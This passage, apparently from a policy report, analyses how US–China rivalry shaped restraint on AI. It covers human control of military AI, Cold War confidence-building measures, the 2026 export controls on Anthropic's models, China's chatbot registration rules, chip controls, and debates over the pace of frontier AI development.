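Read literally, the version about "any military decisions" would end autonomous weapons, since software could not select even one tank without a person taking part. The version about launching an operation would hardly affect them, because a general could order an offensive and then release 10,000 drones to choose their own targets for a week. Bessent did not explain which actions are "major". "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", since an officer who spends only 20 seconds approving a target is still involved.

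A senior American official's summary in an interview does not establish what Xi believes he accepted. China's September statement that AI must stay under human control is consistent with all three versions. A joint text would help because the two governments would have to choose one.

Bessent insisted that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview he argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. His government had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips that Monday. Neither his position nor the restrictions break the understanding, which is easy to accept because both countries can honour it while competing as hard as before.

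### Why analysts call these confidence-building measures

Lonergan argues that the planned dialogue and incident channel are confidence-building measures, not arms control. They might make accidental escalation less likely, but they would not slow either country's development of AI or change the balance of power, and they include no verification or enforcement.

Her description fits the incident channel better than it fits the promises about human control. However well it works, an incident channel only passes on information and does not limit what governments do. A government that promises to keep people involved in military decisions has accepted a limit, even if a vague one. That promise would become arms control if governments agreed on a definition of human control and a way to check compliance.

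The United States and the Soviet Union adopted many such measures during the Cold War. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and the two governments set up a direct teleprinter link the following year. Lyndon Johnson used it in June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty by mistake. He told Soviet leaders that the American aircraft flying towards the area were going to help the ship. Without the message, Soviet officers might have thought the United States was entering the war between Israel and its neighbours.

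In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at once about any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. This agreement is the closest model for the AI channel, and it made clear when a side had to notify the other. A year later they agreed on rules for their warships and aircraft, which had been colliding and staging mock attacks on each other. Naval officers from both sides met every year to go through complaints, even when relations were bad, and serious incidents became less common.

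The rules could not stop a captain who had orders to collide with another ship. In February 1988, two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about whether the Americans had a right to be there. Confidence-building measures reduced accidents and misunderstandings, but they did not resolve disputes, and there is little sign that they slowed the nuclear build-up.

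Some later measures did include inspections. Under the Stockholm agreement of 1986, European states, the United States and Canada had to give 42 days' notice of exercises with 13,000 or more troops, and to admit inspectors from states that doubted what they had been told. Moving from talks to inspections had taken 23 years. Soviet leaders had refused inspections of this kind for decades and accepted them only under Mikhail Gorbachev.

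### Proposals from American and Chinese experts

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. In September 2026, two participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, published proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

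Sisson proposes that only humans be allowed to launch AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Software might malfunction or exceed its instructions, and the victim could not easily tell that from a deliberate attack. Jiang proposes similar red lines and would extend protection to energy, finance and health care. He also asks for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same phrase for very different amounts of automation. A shared definition would be the easiest of the proposals to adopt, and it would fill the largest gap in the Shenzhen understanding.

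Jiang's other idea is a military hotline for AI incidents. For example, an American program defending a naval network might trace an intrusion to a server in China and disable it. If the server also supported a Chinese radar, the operators' screens would go dark, and Chinese software might start to retaliate. A quick call could establish that nobody in Washington had ordered an attack.

A hotline helps only if someone answers it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Chinese officials refused to take calls from their American counterparts. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak to the United States until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take "days if not longer". The experts are preparing for crises that last minutes. Unless Xi gives some officer standing permission to answer,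 calls on a new line would go unanswered as they did on the old one.

China must also have a reason to believe the explanation it hears, since a government that had attacked on purpose would call it an accident too. Suppose Chinese officers think there is a 20 percent chance that such an incident is deliberate. If guilty and innocent governments would give the same explanation, the call does not change that estimate. If the caller also sends technical records that an innocent government could supply 90 percent of the time and a guilty one could forge 10 percent of the time, the probability of a deliberate attack falls to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.72), or about 3 percent. But those records may show how the American defences work, so armed forces will hesitate to send them.

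The two bureaucracies are also poorly matched. China's foreign ministry assigns AI to its arms-control department, which also handles nuclear weapons. In Washington, the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and others share responsibility for AI, and the treasury secretary has been the public face of the recent talks. A treasury secretary can open a dialogue but has no authority over the officers who would have to use a military hotline.

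### The case that limits come only when they are least needed

The strategist Colin Gray gave the best-known argument against arms control in his 1992 book *House of Cards*. He argued that the hostility that makes war likely also makes each side unwilling to give anything up, so states that may well fight can't agree on the limits they badly need, while states that can agree easily are unlikely to fight and hardly need limits.

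Recent talks on military AI fit this pattern closely. The United States and China agreed that a machine should not decide to launch nuclear weapons, which neither country was known to want. They refused, or avoided, binding rules on autonomous weapons, which both expect to use. Landmines, though unrelated to AI, are one of the clearest recent cases of a rival eroding restraint. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had all given up anti-personnel mines by treaty, but decided in 2025 to leave it because they feared Russia and the ban had begun to put them at a disadvantage.

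Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin had answered the argument three decades earlier, in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They argued that enemies share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, so they can cooperate on preventing accidents and false alarms while they remain enemies. The danger of war gives them more reason to do so. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, signed the 1972 naval agreement while backing opposite sides in Vietnam.

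This answer holds for accidents but is much weaker for weapons that work as intended. American and Chinese admirals both gain if Chinese software does not fire by mistake. Neither gains if the other's drones become harder to jam, so a shared fear of accidents gives them no reason to forgo such drones. Gray also assumes that the value of a limit is fixed when states sign it. A promise that required no sacrifice in 2024 could become valuable later, if a future government with a faster warning system is tempted to automate its response. Officials who oppose automation could then cite a presidential commitment.

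### What explains refusal

A government may reject a treaty because it fears a rival, doubts that compliance can be verified, or wants to remain free to use a weapon, but each motive should lead it to negotiate differently. A state that fears its rival should accept a limit that also binds the rival. A state that worries about cheating should ask for inspections, or for rules whose compliance outsiders can observe. A state that simply wants the freedom to use the weapon will oppose the rule no matter who else signs or how good the checks are.

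The objections that Russia and the United States reportedly raised in Geneva look most like a wish to keep a free hand. Any text needed both their votes, so the two rivals could have restrained each other by making each one's consent depend on the other's. Instead, both worked to weaken the text. Their known objections concerned its legal form, its timetable and whether existing law was adequate. Neither country is known to have objected over verification, and both have accepted unverifiable promises elsewhere. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, also attributes the resistance to leading developers' desire for "a freer hand".

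Rivalry may explain why some governments oppose a protocol on autonomous weapons. Russia uses drones against Ukraine every day, and a rule requiring a working radio link to a pilot would favour whichever side is better at jamming. South Korea and Japan have dangerous neighbours and shrinking numbers of young people to recruit. Israel and Turkey both export armed drones, so their motive could be commercial. The United States has fewer such reasons, because its own directive already requires human judgment and testing, and a similar protocol would have held its enemies to a standard it claims to meet. Its opposition makes more sense if it expects to relax that directive, or if the present government objects to any binding international rules.

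Diplomats could test whether rivalry is the reason governments refuse a treaty. The expert group could draft a rule that takes effect only when the United States, Russia and China have all ratified it, which would address the fear of being bound alone. It could also require states to keep records of each attack and show them to investigators after a suspected violation. If a government still refused, that would show that its rival was not the obstacle.

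## How rivalry has affected safety rules for civilian AI

In January 2025 the US government repealed its main safety rules for frontier models so that American companies could stay ahead. Developers no longer had to report their safety tests. In June 2026 the government forced an American company to withdraw two models because China or Russia might use them, which gave officials control over who could use a finished model.

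### The repeal of Biden's rules

Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to notify the government when they trained a model using more than a set amount of computation, and to share the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked it on his first day in office, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*. His AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, presented AI as a contest for global dominance. It told agencies to look for regulations that held AI back and to consider a US state's AI rules when awarding federal money.

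The plan still recommended research on how to understand and control AI systems, and asked the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. CAISI's tests were voluntary. The James Madison Institute, which opposes compulsory approval, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI had submitted models for testing since 2024. The repeal therefore ended a duty and left companies free to continue testing or stop.

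Officials cited competition as their reason for repealing Biden's AI order, but no foreign advance explains the timing. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on the day of the repeal, but Trump had promised during the 2024 campaign to repeal the "dangerous" order, as the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes. Dislike of Biden's rules explains the decision at least as well as competition with China does. The repeal also suited the technology industry, which had bet heavily on a president who would leave it alone, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

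### Government access before release

American policy changed direction after April 2026, when Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model. On 2 June, Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which directed the National Security Agency to measure models' cyber abilities with classified tests and decide which were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had reportedly set the period at 90 days.

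The order expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing, and its opening section praises the government's refusal to "stifle" innovation. The NYU Stern Center argues that the order nevertheless created what a compulsory licensing system would need, because a regulator must be able to measure when a model is dangerous before it can forbid dangerous models.

The order slightly increased restraint over deployment, and an American company's model prompted it. It mentions "adversaries" mainly as thieves of American technology, and it also covers ordinary criminals who use AI to break into computers. Even a government with no foreign rival would have had good reason to want to examine Mythos before criminals did. Rivalry may explain why the order is so mild, since it lists "global AI dominance" as an aim alongside security.

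### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

The government used compulsion ten days after the voluntary system began. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, the public version of a more powerful model called Mythos 5.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the order on voluntary access |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence for any foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disables both |
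| 26 June | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 only to partners it has named to the government |
| 27 June | Approved organisations are due to regain access to Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department withdraws its controls |
| 8 July | News breaks that the government has approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 |
| Early August | The administration completes its "voluntary framework" but does not publish it |

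The 12 June order was a letter telling one company, Anthropic, that it needed a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls on AI models unprecedented. Under export law, giving a foreigner access inside the United States can count as an export, so the letter covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

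The dispute began with a reported jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Officials were acting on findings from Amazon, according to the privacy association IAPP, and a White House official called export controls "a last resort" after hours of pleading with Anthropic. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also reports that the government had first asked the company to pause the release. But Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had seen the technique find only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. If Anthropic was right, withdrawing its models denied a foreign army very little, though the company had an obvious interest in playing down the jailbreak.

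Rivalry was an explicit reason for the US export limits on Anthropic's models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote in a letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also reports a concern that China might copy Mythos by training its own model on Mythos's answers. Semafor could not establish which organisation had gained access to Mythos, so no Chinese act is known to have prompted the letter.

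Hostility towards Anthropic is another possible cause, since the Pentagon had blacklisted the company in February. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* found it hard to tell whether the government was concerned about safety or trying to crush a company it disliked. OpenAI was on much better terms with the government but still had to limit its launch of GPT-5.6, which counts against hostility as the whole explanation.

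### Whether more state control means more restraint

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning institute in Washington, argues that these steps created a licensing system without legislation. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models the unpublished framework covers, who may see it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. He thinks the threat behind the framework is enough to make companies comply. The government had disabled a competitor's best product two weeks before OpenAI agreed to limit its own.

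Later events support him. To get its models back, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for "future models" as well, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. In the letter that allowed Mythos a partial return, Lutnick reserved the right to change who had access "at any time" (quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

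Fear of a rival thus gave Washington more power over AI companies, the opposite of what one would expect from a simple race to the bottom. But the power to block a model is only a means of restraint. A safety rule covers how a model behaves, and treats an American criminal as seriously as a foreign spy. The June letter was closer to a rule for protecting military secrets, because it was about who was using the model, and the government remained willing in principle to let Americans keep using it.

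The way officials used the power also makes it hard to know whether they made anything safer. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The legal basis was weak too. According to an essay for the Harvard Law Review, the Commerce Department had once planned a specific export category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The category would have come from Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which Trump's own officials rescinded in May 2025.

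Rivalry was a reason both to keep a model off the market for 18 days and to let it return. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he cited a new evaluation of the risk that others would divert the models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that he also presented the review as support for American leadership in AI. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned on the same day that such limits could slow American innovation and drive foreign customers to Chinese companies.

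### China's rules for generative AI

China had binding rules for chatbots in August 2023, before either the United States or the European Union, although opponents of American regulation often argue that China will not hold back its own companies. A company must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it offers the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion. The regulator had registered 302 such services by the end of 2024.

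A technical standard from February 2024 sets out the assessment and lists 31 kinds of risk. The company must put together at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The chatbot must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set of harmless ones, so a company cannot pass with a model that refuses everything. Since September 2025, services have also had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video, visibly and in the file's metadata.

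These rules delayed Chinese companies when they were well behind. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, after the regulator approved it. That wait of more than five months is far longer than the 30 days of access in Trump's order.

China's government softened its rules for generative AI before adopting them. The April 2023 draft would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, while the July version required them only to take effective steps to improve the data. The final text also exempted research and products not offered to the public. Competition with the United States probably contributed, since ChatGPT had shown how far ahead American companies were, but the government also faced a weak economy and complaints about the draft from Chinese companies and legal scholars.

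China is therefore willing to regulate AI, but this evidence does not show that it would limit the development of the most capable models. Most of the 31 risks concern forbidden political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and people's legal rights, and a company could train a dangerous model in its own laboratory without breaking the registration rules. The Communist Party was willing to slow down AI products to protect its control over information, but it has not yet shown that it would slow down research to prevent an accident.

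### The delay to Europe's AI Act

The EU's AI Act took effect in stages from August 2024. Its requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying most of them until as late as December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices until August 2028.

The Commission presented the whole package of changes as a way to make Europe more competitive, following a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, which warned that Europe was falling behind the United States and China in advanced technology. It attributed the delay itself to late technical standards, which would have left companies having to obey rules without knowing how to show that they complied. In July 2025 the heads of 46 European companies, including the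 AI developer Mistral, had already asked for a two-year pause.

Competition with other economies therefore helped loosen the EU's AI Act, but late standards would have caused problems even without it. The Commission's proposal also did not change the start date of the rules for frontier models. Since August 2025, companies that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations have had to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. If the Commission had mainly feared losing the AI race, it would have had the most reason to postpone these duties. It was mainly worried about costs to ordinary companies that use AI, and military security had little to do with its decision.

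### Chip controls as a way to buy time

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Some supporters see this as a safety measure as well as a military one, because limiting China's chips extends the American lead and gives companies more months to run tests without being overtaken. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, so if enmity is 0.4, raising the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 raises safety from 0.5 to 0.75.

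The objection is that the controls also raise enmity. If they raise it from 0.4 to 0.8, safety falls to about 0.38, below where it started. In this model, controls help only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than enmity. Nobody can measure either quantity well, but there are signs of mistrust. At the Geneva talks of May 2024, the Chinese side protested against American restrictions. In December 2024, China banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, a day after Washington tightened its controls.

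Critics also say the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance. China was already trying to make its own chips under an industrial plan from 2015, but the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips that were worse than Nvidia's, and those purchases fund the development of better ones. In the short run, the controls hurt Chinese companies. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The controls may therefore extend the American lead for some years and shrink it afterwards. That would suit a plan to solve the main safety problems quickly, but not a long rivalry.

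Governments can stop chips at a border, but model weights are harder to control. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so export controls work only at the right chokepoints. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies publish their models' weights, which the United States cannot recall through export licensing.

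The argument also depends on the leader spending its extra time on safety. American governments have controlled chip exports for four years, and in that time they have repealed the duty to report safety tests and told the armed forces that moving slowly was the greater danger. Trump has also bargained with the controls, though a government that wanted the lead mainly for safety would have had no reason to bargain part of it away. In December 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia sell China its powerful H200 chip in return for a quarter of the revenue, and in November 2026 his government tightened the restrictions again.

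### The 2026 debate over pace

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has tried to combine slower AI development with staying ahead of China. In a September 2026 essay, he proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call.

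Trump preferred a voluntary promise, and on 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising self-regulation. The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, The Star, 2026), seven weeks before he reached an understanding with Xi in Shenzhen.

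Amodei published a fuller plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November (Amodei, 2026). It outlines a law with risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside laboratories, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successor, and government power over the pace of the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

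China is both Amodei's reason for not stopping and the main difficulty for his plan, because an American law would not bind Chinese laboratories. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and releases two much stronger models a year, and each wait under the plan delays it by a full 90 days. If China lost no time, the American lead would be gone in about a year. The real loss should be smaller, because companies could continue other work during the wait and Chinese developers learn partly from American models. The plan still needs either effective chip controls or Chinese agreement. Amodei asks for both, although the controls may make the agreement harder to get.

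According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. A company of Anthropic's size can pay for audits and resident evaluators far more easily than a new competitor, and chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors. But the speed limit would restrict the leading companies most, because they have the models that could build better ones. Anthropic also suffered from arbitrary government power in June, and a law with clear procedures would protect it. Opponents of the plan have interests too, since Nvidia earns more when it can sell to China.

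Amodei also claims that competition can improve safety. He says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies become more interested in that practice. This could happen between firms that compete for the same engineers. It has no obvious equivalent between governments, since few Chinese engineers who prefer American safety rules can move to the United States to work under them. His evidence is his own observations, and he concedes that a leading company also speeds up the whole field.

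*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Anthropic's proposals were poorly received outside the company. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects the outlook to change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, though Trump may resist any bill they pass. Voters' unhappiness with AI at the November elections has done more to bring such a law closer than anything China has done.

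### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced an international declaration on frontier models. Its signatories are nine governments, including France, Britain, Japan and Canada, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). They promise common methods of evaluation, ways to shut models down and faster warnings about serious incidents. Developers have to accept independent evaluators only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French group CeSIA complained that it was too weak (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

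Bessent represented the United States, but neither the United States nor China signed the text. Neither government is known to have given a reason. Fear of falling behind is a poor explanation, because the text would hardly have slowed anyone, and American companies with more to lose from a slowdown did sign. Washington may have found it harder to accept the commitment to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format, since it classifies its own tests and keeps its framework secret. China has long preferred to discuss AI at the United Nations, where it has more influence than at a meeting called by France.

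An earlier declaration, issued in Paris in February 2025, also counts against rivalry as the explanation. China signed it, but the United States and Britain refused. If the American government had held back only because it feared being bound by commitments that China had not made, it could have signed in Paris.
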